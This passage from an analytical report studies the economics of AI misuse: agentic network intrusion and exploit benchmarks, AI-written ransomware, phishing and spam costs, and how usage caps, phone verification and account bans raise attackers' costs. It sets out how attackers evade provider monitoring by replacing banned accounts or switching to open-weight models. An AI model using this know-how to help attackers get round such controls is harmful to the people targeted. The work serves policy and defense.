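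One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley explains that the agent starts on an ordinary machine without passwords and has to steal credentials, move between machines and finally copy an internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The Decoder published a chart of steps completed against tokens used. GPT-4o's curve levels off early, but the curves for GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first withheld from general release, climb steeply after a million tokens. According to Crosley, the strongest models were still improving when they reached the token limit, while weaker ones, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, had stalled.

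So a lower price helps an attacker with a strong model much more than one with a weak model, who gains little from extra tokens. A price rise can also set an attacker back more than the number of lost steps suggests, because an attacker who runs out of money at step 22 has completed most of the attack but may have nothing to sell.

Claude Opus 4.6 got exactly that far in its best run. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the run cost about $80 and took around ten hours. That is only 80 cents per million tokens, probably because most of the tokens were cached. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would cost about $400. The Decoder reports that the first version AISI tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so each completed attack would cost about $1,300.

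Bowley estimates that the same work would take a person about 14 hours. At $100 an hour, a skilled tester would cost $1,400, almost the same as the model. The model would be far cheaper than the tester if its price fell to a tenth, and far more expensive if its price rose tenfold. Real networks may require more attempts, since nobody was defending the simulated one.

The difference between the cost of a run and the cost of a result is even larger when the agent has to find a new flaw. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw. The successful run cost less than $50, but Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed. It did a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The other runs produced several dozen lesser findings. If there were 40 findings in all, they cost about $500 each.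 An attacker who could use only the most serious flaw would have paid the full $20,000 for it, about 400 times the cost of the successful run.

For the same reason, a more expensive model can cost less per success. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a test in which models get two hours to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded with 15 of 898 flaws and Mythos Preview with 157. If both used the same number of tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per attempt but about half as much per success.

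Before choosing a target, an attacker can see how much money a smart contract on a public blockchain holds, which is the visible value that Herley's targeted attacker needs. Xiao and colleagues found that this amount largely determined how much an attacker could take, while the complexity of the flaw made no clear difference. They started with 9.4 million contracts and used simple filters, including a minimum of $1,000 in tradeable funds, to cut the list to 2,849. At $1.22 per run, searching all 9.4 million would have cost $11.5 million.

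The value is also concentrated. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the money that agents took in the part of their benchmark that covered the most recent thefts. Cheng and colleagues later tested Mythos Preview on 12 contracts that real thieves had robbed in 2026. With eight attempts at each contract, it took $35 million in simulation. Even at $100 per attempt, the inference would have cost less than $10,000. These contracts were already known to have flaws, so the comparison leaves out the cost of searching for vulnerable contracts. Still, an attacker facing higher prices could raise the minimum value of the contracts they target from $1,000 to $10,000 or more. Higher prices would therefore mainly protect the owners of small contracts, with almost no benefit to the owners of the richest ones.

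Some stages of a computer attack need very little inference. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of ransomware, software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A language model wrote the malicious code during the attack. A full run used 23,000 tokens, which they estimated would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's rates. That is about $30 per million tokens, which seems high. At Fable 5.2's average of $16 per million, the run would cost about $0.37. Both costs are negligible compared with the average ransom they cite, which is more than $2 million.

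The 70 cents covers only what happens on a computer the attacker already controls. It leaves out breaking in, getting past security software, spreading to other machines, negotiating with the victim and collecting money. Raz and colleagues argue that automation makes smaller victims worth attacking because criminals need fewer skilled staff. That is plausible only if these other stages also become cheap. If spreading through a network costs $1,300, as it did in AISI's simulation, that stage alone costs nearly 2,000 times as much as the ransomware run.

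Raising list prices would not affect the prototype, which Raz and colleagues tested on two open-weight models. They chose open-weight models partly because commercial providers might have suspended their accounts. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, while the smaller one did so in only one of eight runs.

### Biological weapons

A person trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model can supply only advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the advice helps. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without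 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A later analysis of all five tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this could have been chance.

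People who used more tokens per session were not reliably better at growing cells. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, but it is not evidence that a bigger inference budget would have solved their problems. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including the models.

Inference was also cheap compared with labor and the laboratory. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial. If each prompt used 5,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, inference would cost about $65 per participant with Fable 5.2. The 156 hours of work would cost $2,340 at $15 an hour, and the laboratory would cost much more. A tenfold rise in the price of inference would add less than $600.

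Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The price would then matter even less, because better advice would be worth more to an attacker who, having already obtained a laboratory, is unlikely to give up over a few hundred dollars.

### What a tenfold price change would do

The next table applies a tenfold change in the price of inference to one example from each class. The costs include a tenth of a cent for delivering the email, the phone line for the call, and wages for the laboratory work, but not the laboratory itself. For the call, the change applies to the speech models as well as the language model.

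| Example | Current cost | At ten times the price | At a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised email with Haiku 5.5 | 0.12 cents | 0.26 cents | 0.10 cents |
| Automated scam call | 39 cents | $3.56 | 7 cents |
| New flaw in a small smart contract | $1,738 | $17,380 | $174 |
| Eight weeks of laboratory work | $2,405 | $2,986 | $2,346 |

Searches for software flaws are the most sensitive to the price. Xiao and colleagues' agent found flaws worth an average of $1,847. At ten times the price, finding each one would cost over $15,000 more than it was worth, and at a tenth of the price, the profit on each would rise from $109 to about $1,670. The cost of a scam call rises almost as steeply with the price, but a fraudster can replace the model with a low-paid caller, whereas nobody can hire a person to examine a smart contract for $1.22. A price rise would stop some searches altogether,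 while some phone fraud would continue with human callers.

None of this is obvious from the cost per attempt, which was $1.22 for the smart contracts and about $20 for OpenBSD. If each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *a*/*p*. An attacker who can afford *n* independent attempts has a

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

chance of at least one success. Suppose a $20 run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a serious flaw. A budget of $20,000 buys 1,000 runs and a 63% chance of success. At ten times the price it buys 100 runs, and the chance falls to under 10%. If each run had a 50% chance instead, an attacker with enough money for ten runs would be almost certain to succeed, and would still have an even chance after a tenfold price rise.

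Attackers can offset a higher price by choosing better targets. A filter that discarded 90% of the contracts but kept every flawed one would cut the cost per flaw tenfold, cancelling a tenfold price rise. Xiao and colleagues used only simple filters and expected real attackers to do better, for example by looking for suspicious patterns in a contract's code before running an agent on it.

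## Charging for every message: the evidence from email spam

A price can deter misuse only if attackers pay it themselves and it burdens them more than it burdens everyone else. Email spam is a good test of both conditions. Spammers earn so little per message that even a tiny charge ought to stop them, and computer scientists have studied such a charge since the early 1990s.

### Paying with computing time

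In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that people spend computing time, rather than money, to send email. As Dwork, Goldberg and Naor later summarised the idea in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, a stranger emailing someone must attach proof that their computer did some work for that recipient and that message. If the work takes ten seconds, someone who sends 20 emails a day will hardly notice it, but a computer running day and night can send only 8,640 a day. This kind of scheme is called *proof of work*.

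The best-known version is hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer puts the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. The computer keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient's computer can check the answer with a single calculation. Since the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer has to solve a new one for each recipient.

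One difficulty is that computers run at very different speeds. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast PC in 2004 could take more than an hour on a handheld device. Dwork and colleagues reduced the gap by designing puzzles whose solving time depends on how fast a computer reads its memory. Their puzzle took only about four times as long on a cheap set-top box as on a fast workstation.

### How long the puzzle has to take

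Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that about 260 million computers were sending 25 billion legitimate emails a day, and they exempted the roughly 40% that went to mailing lists. That left about 60 emails per computer per day. A puzzle that takes *C* seconds limits a computer to 86,400/*C* emails a day, and the scheme is workable only if that limit is far above 60.

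Suppose first that spammers buy their own computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring the total to about $1. Laurie and Clayton allowed another $1 per machine for the spammer's own pay. If spammers charge advertisers 0.1 cents per email, each machine has to send 2,000 emails a day to earn that $2. If the machine must solve a 43-second puzzle for each email, it can send only about 2,000 a day.

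The going rate in 2004 was much lower, about 0.005 cents per email, and a 2.2-second puzzle would have been enough at that rate. But Laurie and Clayton expected the rate to rise if spam became harder to send. About three emails in 100,000 led to a sale, so an advertiser paying 0.1 cents per email would spend $33 per sale. Many could afford that. A mortgage lead was worth $50, and some companies sold fake medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make.

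The limit of 2,000 emails is 33 times what an average computer sends. But spammers would buy fast machines, while other people would use whatever they already had. Adjusting for a fourfold difference in speed reduces the margin to a factor of about 8. The spammer would still earn the $1 of pay, and eliminating that would take an 86-second puzzle, which would halve the margin.

The second calculation assumes that spammers use other people's computers, as many already did. With a million hijacked machines, each would have to send 47,000 emails a day to maintain the spam volume of 2004. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email means limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per email. The margin is then about 4. Laurie and Clayton didn't divide by four again, because the hijacked computers would be a mixture of fast and slow ones.

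The next table adds two cases to theirs, the margin at the 2004 rate and the result if spammers controlled three million machines. Three million is plausible because the MyDoom virus had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, and the same share worldwide would be about three million computers.

| Spammers' computers | Emails per machine per day | Puzzle | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
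| Bought, at 0.005 cents per email | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds | 167 |
| Bought, at 0.1 cents per email | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 8 |
| One million hijacked | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 |
| Three million hijacked | 83 | 17 minutes | 1.4 |

A puzzle can't make email unprofitable for a spammer who uses hijacked machines, because the spammer pays nothing for the computing time. It can only limit how many emails each machine sends, so the total depends on how many machines the spammer has hijacked. To cut spam to 0.1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each of a million hijacked machines to 25 emails a day, which is fewer than an ordinary computer needs to send.

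### The legitimate senders it would block

A margin of 4 or 8 might be enough if everyone sent about the same amount of email. Laurie and Clayton checked this with one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of the British provider, leaving out those with viruses or faulty settings. Of these customers, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, but 1.56% sent more than four times that number and 0.62% sent more than eight times. If the same shares held for the 578 million people who used email in 2004, the puzzle would have prevented between 3.6 million and 9 million of them from sending some of their email. Some heavy senders ran mailing lists and might have been exempt, but others were businesses.

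The hourly figures are worse, because many people turn on a computer, send their email and turn it off again. The 43-second puzzle allows about 83 emails an hour and the 346-second puzzle about 11. Around 5% of customers exceeded the 83-email limit in their active hours, and 13% exceeded the 11-email limit. (Laurie and Clayton print these percentages in the opposite order, but the lower limit must affect more people.) These customers could still have sent their email by leaving the computer on, but 20 emails would have taken almost two hours with the 346-second puzzle.

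Part of the trouble comes from charging in computing time. A computer has only 86,400 seconds in a day, so a busy office has to buy more machines to send more than that limit allows. A charge of 0.1 cents per email would cost an average sender 6 cents a day and someone who sends 500 emails a day 50 cents, which few businesses would mind. AI providers charge money, so their prices are less likely to shut out heavy legitimate users.

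Theft is a worse problem for AI because a hijacked computer can do only as much work as its hardware allows, while a stolen API key may have no such limit. Laurie and Clayton recommend that anyone considering proof of work for another purpose first ask how much money attackers can spend and how many resources they can steal, and the same advice applies to inference prices.

### A lower charge for trusted senders

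Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted that giving every sender the same puzzle fails and proposed basing its difficulty on the sender's record. A trusted sender solves a 10-second puzzle for each email, while new senders and anyone recently caught sending spam solve a 350-second one. After one detected spam email, a sender must solve the longer puzzle for each of the next 14 emails and is then forgiven.

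Liu and Camp simulated the scheme with a filter that recognises 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email and legitimate senders 52. The second figure is easy to check. A legitimate sender pays the high charge whenever the filter has wrongly flagged at least one of their last *m* emails, so with a false-alarm rate of *p*, a low charge *L* and a high charge *H*, the average is about

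*L* + (*H* − *L*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*)

These numbers give 55 seconds. At 52 seconds per email, a legitimate sender can send about 1,660 emails a day, compared with 250 under the uniform charge. Liu and Camp took their other figures from an earlier version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, which contained an arithmetic mistake, but the corrected figures are similar enough that it makes little difference.

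The system can work even if the filter misses a lot of spam. In another of Liu and Camp's simulations, the filter caught only 60% of spam, but spammers still averaged 348 seconds because one detection raises the time required for many emails. False alarms matter much more. Liu and Camp tested false-alarm rates of zero and 1%. If the rate is 5%, the formula gives legitimate senders an average of 184 seconds, and most of the benefit disappears. The accuracy figures came from companies that sold spam filters, and Liu and Camp suspected that some of them were targets rather than measurements.

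New senders also need 82 minutes of computing to send their first 14 emails. Liu and Camp justify this with an industry estimate that more than 95% of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious, but a legitimate sender with a new computer would still have to do the same computing.

A more basic objection is that a filter this accurate would almost be enough without the puzzle. If it deleted the spam it recognised, 470 million of the 47 billion daily spam emails would get through, about 2% of the volume of legitimate email. The puzzle would only have to reduce that to 1%. The puzzle's main advantage is that the filter's mistakes do less harm, because a legitimate sender who is misjudged loses some computing time instead of the email. So the scheme probably can work on its own assumptions, but mostly because the filter can tell spammers from legitimate senders. An AI provider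 that gives new accounts less access than established ones relies on the same ability.

The scheme also assumes that everyone adopts it at once. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), acknowledged that few email systems used proof of work and that similar schemes, such as making strangers answer a challenge before their email arrives, had not reduced spam worldwide. Low adoption was one possible explanation. The first email service to require puzzles would have had to either reject ordinary email from everyone else or keep accepting email without puzzles. An AI company can raise its prices alone, but its customers, including criminals, can then switch to a competitor.

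### What one spam campaign earned

Laurie and Clayton had to rely on newspaper reports for how often spam leads to a sale. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this rate by infiltrating a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) called Storm. Storm's operators sent instructions to the computers through relay machines. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the emails that Storm was already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website.

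One of the campaigns advertised an online pharmacy. The researchers' copy of the site worked until a customer tried to check out, then showed an error message. The researchers counted each attempted checkout as a sale, although some customers might not have completed the payment.

Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails with the altered links. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 of them ended in a sale, which is one sale for every 12 million emails. The orders came to $2,731.88.

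Spammers who advertise for a pharmacy usually split the revenue with it about equally, which would leave them $1,366, or $3.93 per million emails. Delivery at the retail price of just under $80 per million would have cost more than $25,000, so anyone paying that price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the campaign themselves, because the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm to new computers. The main cost would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day before the split.

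Hijacked computers still had an effective price, because their operators could have rented them out. If enough customers had been willing to pay $80 per million emails, sending other people's spam would have earned about 20 times as much as selling pills. Presumably there weren't enough. Kanich and colleagues thought the market for spam delivery was still too small to have competitive prices.

The researchers strongly warn against applying their sales rate to other campaigns. The rate comes from one product, one botnet and less than a month of data. With only 28 sales, chance could easily have produced anything from 19 to 40. Even 40 sales would have covered less than a tenth of the retail cost of delivery, so it is fairly safe to conclude that this campaign would have lost money at retail prices, but a different product might have sold much better.

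Proof of work fails against this campaign because the spammers stole their machines. If they had bought them, it would have stopped the campaign easily. At revenue of $3.93 per million emails, a machine that costs $1 a day has to send about 254,000 emails a day to pay for itself. A puzzle that takes a third of a second per email would keep it from sending that many and leave legitimate senders a margin of about 1,000, even after allowing for slower computers.

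Laurie and Clayton may have underestimated the puzzle's effect, because they treated the number of hijacked machines as fixed. Storm also spread by email, and in one of its greeting-card campaigns, about one email in 265,000 led someone to install it. The hijacked computers in Laurie and Clayton's data sent an average of 21,000 emails a day, and at that rate a machine would infect another in about 13 days. If each email required a 346-second puzzle, infecting another machine would take nearly three years. Malicious software can spread in other ways, so the puzzle would have slowed the growth of botnets without necessarily stopping it.

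The Storm data also suggest a weakness in Liu and Camp's scheme, which depends on catching hijacked computers quickly. Kanich and colleagues compared Storm's machines with a public blacklist of spam senders. Of the machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% were on the list at some point, most of them before the researchers first saw them receive instructions. The rest of these were listed after a median of 1.5 hours. In that time, a computer with a good record could solve 540 ten-second puzzles, enough to send more than twice the 250 emails a day that Laurie and Clayton's target allows.

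Ordinary spam filters did much of what the puzzle was supposed to do. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. At $80 per million emails sent, each one that reached a Gmail inbox would have cost the spammer $1.17. Filtering raises the spammer's cost per reader thousands of times over, and it affects legitimate senders only when it makes a mistake.

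### When a separate AI-written email is worth its cost

Storm's computers varied each email by filling in templates from lists of words, which cost almost nothing. A language model can write a new email for each person, but then every email has an inference cost. At 0.2 cents each, the lower estimate from Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, a million separately written emails cost $2,000. The Storm campaign kept $3.93 per million emails, so each email would have had to bring in about 500 times as much to cover the cost of writing it separately.

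With Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.016 cents per email or $160 per million, each one would have to be about 42 times as valuable.

Personalisation doesn't seem to help nearly that much. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. For 3,310 of them, an automated system searched the web for the person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email based on the summary. Of these people, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with about 4% in the groups that got a generic email, whether a person or a model had written it. Czybik and colleagues estimate that personalisation increased the click rate 2.74-fold and cost about 3 cents per email.

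The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks, and it let the emails past its spam filter. Staff who clicked also did not necessarily give up their passwords. Still, this is much better evidence than volunteers' ratings of emails addressed to someone else.

If personalising an email multiplies its revenue by *k*, personalisation is profitable when the ordinary email brings in more than *c*/(*k* − 1), where *c* is the cost of personalising it. The last column of the table uses *k* = 2.74.

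| Cost of writing each email separately | Cost per million | Increase in value needed for Storm's pharmacy spam | Revenue per million ordinary emails needed for a 2.74-fold increase to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.016 cents | $160 | 42-fold | $92 |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 0.2 cents | $2,000 | 510-fold | $1,150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 1.3 cents | $13,000 | 3,300-fold | $7,500 |
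| Czybik and colleagues, 3 cents | $30,000 | 7,600-fold | $17,200 |

Pharmacy spam earns $3.93 per million emails, far too little to cover the cost in any row. A phishing campaign that earns one cent per email, or $10,000 per million, could cover the cost in every row except the last. The price of inference keeps separately written text out of the lowest-earning spam but has much less effect on fraud that earns more per message. Laurie and Clayton expected their puzzle to produce the same pattern, eliminating the least profitable spam first.

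Spending more on each email doesn't always help. Czybik and colleagues found that people with the most public information about them clicked significantly less often than those with less, even though the model had more material to work with. A human expert who spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails did better than the model, with 24.2% of recipients clicking. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $9.60 per click, compared with 30 cents for the automated system. The system ran open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware, so a price increase by an AI company would not have changed its 3-cent cost.

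A 42-fold or even 500-fold increase is not impossible, but it would probably have to come from getting past filters. If only one email in 14,600 reaches an inbox, a new text that always got through would be worth thousands of times as much, even if it was dull. But changing the text is unlikely to achieve that, because many mail servers also reject email from blacklisted computers.

The easier solution is to reuse the text. Suppose a spammer with Storm's revenue spends a tenth of it, or 39 cents per million emails, on writing. At 0.2 cents per text, that buys about 200 different texts, each sent to roughly 5,000 people. With Haiku 5.5, the same budget buys nearly 2,500 texts, each sent to about 400 people. With reuse, even a tenfold rise in the price of inference only reduces the number of versions.

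### How much spam AI now writes

Spammers have adopted language models even though they earn little per message. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails detected by the security company Barracuda. Nobody can tell for certain whether a model wrote a particular email, so they calibrated three detection methods on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, when people must have written almost all of them. With the most precise method, they estimated that models had generated at least 51% of spam by April 2025.

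That figure counts emails rather than distinct texts, so one AI-written message sent to a million people counts a million times. Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers use models to polish their writing and to produce several versions of the same message, which costs far less than writing to each person separately. Their sample leaves out emails that Barracuda failed to detect, which might be the best-written ones.

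The share was much lower, at least 14%, for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone the victim deals with at work, often to get a payment. A fraudster who sends only a few carefully chosen messages can easily write them by hand, so a model saves little work. If the price of inference were holding criminals back, the share should have been higher for this type of fraud, because one success can pay for an enormous number of AI-written emails.

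## Usage limits, payment checks and account bans

An AI provider can make misuse more expensive without raising its prices. It can cap each account's usage, ask customers to prove who they are, and ban those who break its rules. Each measure creates a different kind of friction for attackers.

Attackers pay for every token they use, but a usage cap doesn't affect them until they reach it, when they have to wait or open another account. An identity check requires time, a phone number or a document once per account, regardless of how much the account produces, and makes the attacker easier to trace. An attacker who is banned loses whatever is left of the account, including any subscription they have paid for, and has to sign up again.

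The measures depend on one another. A ban achieves little if the attacker can open a new account in a minute. A strict identity check adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost per token if the provider never closes the account, because the attacker only has to pass the check once.

### The price of an account that won't last

Suppose an attacker pays *A* for an account, spends labour worth *L* on opening it, and gets *T* tokens out of it before the provider bans it. Spreading the cost over the tokens gives

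effective price = (*A* + *L*) ÷ *T*

If the provider also charges by the token, its list price adds to the effective price. The $20 subscription that yields five million tokens has an effective price of $4 per million. Half an hour of work at $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Musser's calculations, raises that to $4.55.

A usage cap limits *T*. An account capped at a million tokens a day that lasts three days yields at most three million tokens, however fast the attacker works.

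On free plans *A* is zero or close to it, so the cost depends only on caps and labour. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026), written for the security company Intezer, lists the caps on several free plans. The last column of the table applies them to a fraudster who wants 10,000 phishing emails a day and sends one 800-token request for each. The count ignores any cap on tokens where Fishbein lists only a cap on requests.

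| Free plan | Cap | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1 billion tokens a month | 1 |
| Groq, small Llama model | 14,400 requests a day | 1 |
| Cerebras | 14,400 requests and about 1 million tokens a day | 8 |
| Groq, large Llama model | 1,000 requests a day | 10 |
| OpenRouter | 50 requests a day | 200 |
| Cohere | 1,000 requests a month | 300 |
| SambaNova | 20 requests and 200,000 tokens a day | 500 |

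An agent runs into different caps because it makes few requests but sends many tokens. A 400-step session sends about 160 million tokens in 400 requests, which would use up a Cerebras account's token allowance for 160 days. A Mistral account could run six such sessions a month. A SambaNova account could not finish one, because after about 100 steps a single request would exceed the daily token allowance. Providers should therefore cap requests to limit spam and cap tokens to limit long-running agents.

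Opening free accounts takes labour, which Fishbein doesn't count in writing that someone with a pool of them gets as many tokens as they want without paying. If opening an account takes five minutes, it costs 46 cents at Musser's average wage. A Cerebras account that lasts one day then has an effective price of 46 cents per million tokens, while GPT-6 Luna writes the same emails for 25 cents per million. The free account has to last two days to be cheaper. Opening the 500 SambaNova accounts would take almost 42 hours, and Luna would write the same emails for $2 a day.

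A free plan probably attracts attackers more by lowering the expected punishment than by saving them money. As Fishbein points out, a payment method leaves a trail for investigators, and a free account doesn't. The drawback is quality, since the models Fishbein lists for Groq and Cerebras are all open-weight ones, which an attacker could also run elsewhere.

All of this assumes that a person opens the accounts by hand. If software can open them, *L* falls almost to zero, and the caps hardly matter unless sign-up requires something that costs money.

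### What a fake account sells for

A phone number is the most common requirement of that kind. Most online platforms text a code to each new user, and vendors openly sell access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in the journal *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

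The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average verification prices for the year to July 2025. They were $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. Prices also varied by platform, from 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Cheap verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. If both charged 26 cents per attempt, a successful verification would cost $1.24 with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second.

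None of these prices is for an AI account, but getting past a similar check should cost about as much, which would add little to the cost of labour. In the United States, 26 cents pays for less than three minutes of work by Musser's average worker.

An AI company can't do much about the price either. Dek, one of the study's leaders, explains that vendors use each SIM card on hundreds of platforms and recover its cost from the most popular ones, so the price for any single platform can stay very low. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. Governments and phone companies set those conditions. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of cards behind this trade, in April 2025, but most of the prices above are from before then.

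### What a ban costs a propagandist

Musser's model of propaganda shows how far bans can offset cheap inference. In the basic version, a usable post costs (*h*/*a* + *i*) ÷ *u*, where *h*/*a* is the cost of reviewing a draft, *i* is the inference cost per draft, and *u* is the share of drafts that are usable.

Now let *d* be the chance that the provider detects the misuse from any one draft, and *R* the cost of replacing the account afterwards. Each draft then carries an expected penalty of *dR*, and a usable post costs

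(*h*/*a* + *i* + *dR*) ÷ *u*

The penalty applies to rejected drafts too, because the provider sees everything the model writes. A campaign of *n* usable posts needs *n*/*u* drafts, so the propagandist can expect *dn*/*u* bans on average. Musser draws the actual number from a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting independent events that happen at a steady rate. The propagandist goes back to human writers if the total cost rises above *nh*, the cost of having people write every post, so monitoring can never cost a propagandist more than the model would have saved.

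For *R*, Musser assumes that starting again takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, at an average cost of $6.84. Musser's calculation is another form of the effective-price formula, since an account lasts for an average of 1/*d* drafts. At a detection chance of 1%, it lasts for 100 drafts, and the expected penalty is 6.84 cents per draft, about seven times the one cent that Musser allows for inference. With GPT-6 Luna, which writes a draft for 0.007 cents, the penalty would be nearly 1,000 times the inference cost.

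The next table uses Musser's average costs, with review five times as fast as writing and 75% of drafts usable.

| Chance of detection per draft | Average drafts before a ban | Expected penalty per draft | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.07 cents | 13.2 cents |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.7 cents | 14.0 cents |
| 1% | 100 | 6.8 cents | 22.2 cents |
| 10% | 10 | 68 cents | 44 cents, from human writers |

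Musser finds that monitoring hardly affects the propagandist's costs when the detection rate is below about 0.1%. Between 0.1% and 1%, costs rise by roughly the same dollar amount whether the model is good or mediocre. Somewhere between 1% and 10%, bans cancel out the model's savings and the propagandist stops using it, so better detection beyond that point has no further effect. Deterring the use of a better model takes a higher detection rate because the model saves the propagandist more.

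For a model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time, Musser estimates that full deterrence requires a detection rate of about 4%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 12%. The averages in the table give 3.4%. Musser doesn't estimate how often real providers detect misuse, so the model can't show which range they fall in.

The assumption that the chance of detection stays constant is also doubtful, because a provider can probably recognise a propaganda account more easily after 500 similar posts than after one.

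The result depends as much on the cost of replacing a banned account (*R*) as on the chance of detection (*d*), and Musser admits that the range for *R* may be generous. Suppose a replacement account costs 72 cents, counting five minutes of labor and a 26-cent phone verification. A 1% chance of detection then adds only 0.7 cents to the cost of each draft, and the provider would have to catch about a third of all drafts for full deterrence. If a replacement cost $232 instead, catching one draft in 1,000 would be enough.

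A subscription paid in advance raises *R* because a user who loses the account also loses the subscription. Musser compares a free version of ChatGPT that produces 85% usable drafts with a $20 version that produces 100%. Once the chance of detection exceeds 0.09%, the propagandist does better with the free version.

Refusals raise the cost of a usable post by lowering *u*, the usable share. If a model's safety training cut *u* from 75% to 50%, a usable post would cost 19.6 cents instead of 13.1. Bans would need a detection chance of about 0.7% to raise the cost by the same amount.

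### The ceiling that open-weight models set

So far the propagandist's only alternative has been to hire writers. An open-weight model, which comes with no account to ban, is another. Let *u*₁ be the usable share for the closed model and *u*₂ the share for the open one. If inference costs the same for both, the propagandist switches to the open model once

*dR* > (*h*/*a* + *i*) × (*u*₁ − *u*₂) ÷ *u*₂

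If the open model is 90% as good, the last factor is one ninth. A draft costs 9.8 cents before penalties, so the propagandist switches to the open model when the expected penalty reaches 1.1 cents. With Musser's *R*, that happens at a detection chance of about 0.16%. Beyond that point, better monitoring doesn't raise the propagandist's costs, because they have already switched.

This limits what bans can achieve. Musser finds that monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts if more than half the drafts from both the closed and open models are usable and the open model is 90% as good as the closed one. Based on the table's averages, the added cost is $145,000 when 75% of the closed model's drafts are usable. Switching from human writers to a model saves more than $3 million on the same campaign, so the propagandist keeps over 90% of the savings despite monitoring.

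Musser also reports a much higher ceiling of $740,000 for the case where 70% of the open model's drafts are usable and 75% of the closed model's are. This contradicts the earlier result, because a narrower gap between the models should give a lower ceiling. The formula gives about $93,000, so the $740,000 figure is probably a mistake.

Setting up an open-weight model takes some money and effort. Musser considers a propagandist who can spend $600 to make one as good as the closed model. If the closed model's provider detects 0.1% of drafts, switching saves money for campaigns of more than roughly 130,000 posts. For smaller campaigns, it is cheaper to keep replacing banned accounts. Some propagandists may also stay with a familiar product even when switching would save money, in which case monitoring costs them more than the formula suggests.

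The gap between open and closed models now depends on the task, and for short political posts it is probably negligible. GPT-4 was the expensive option in Musser's calculation, but by the end of 2024 Phi 4, a small open-weight model, had overtaken it on science questions. If an open model and a closed one are equally good, the ceiling is zero, and a propagandist gains nothing by using the closed model and putting up with bans.

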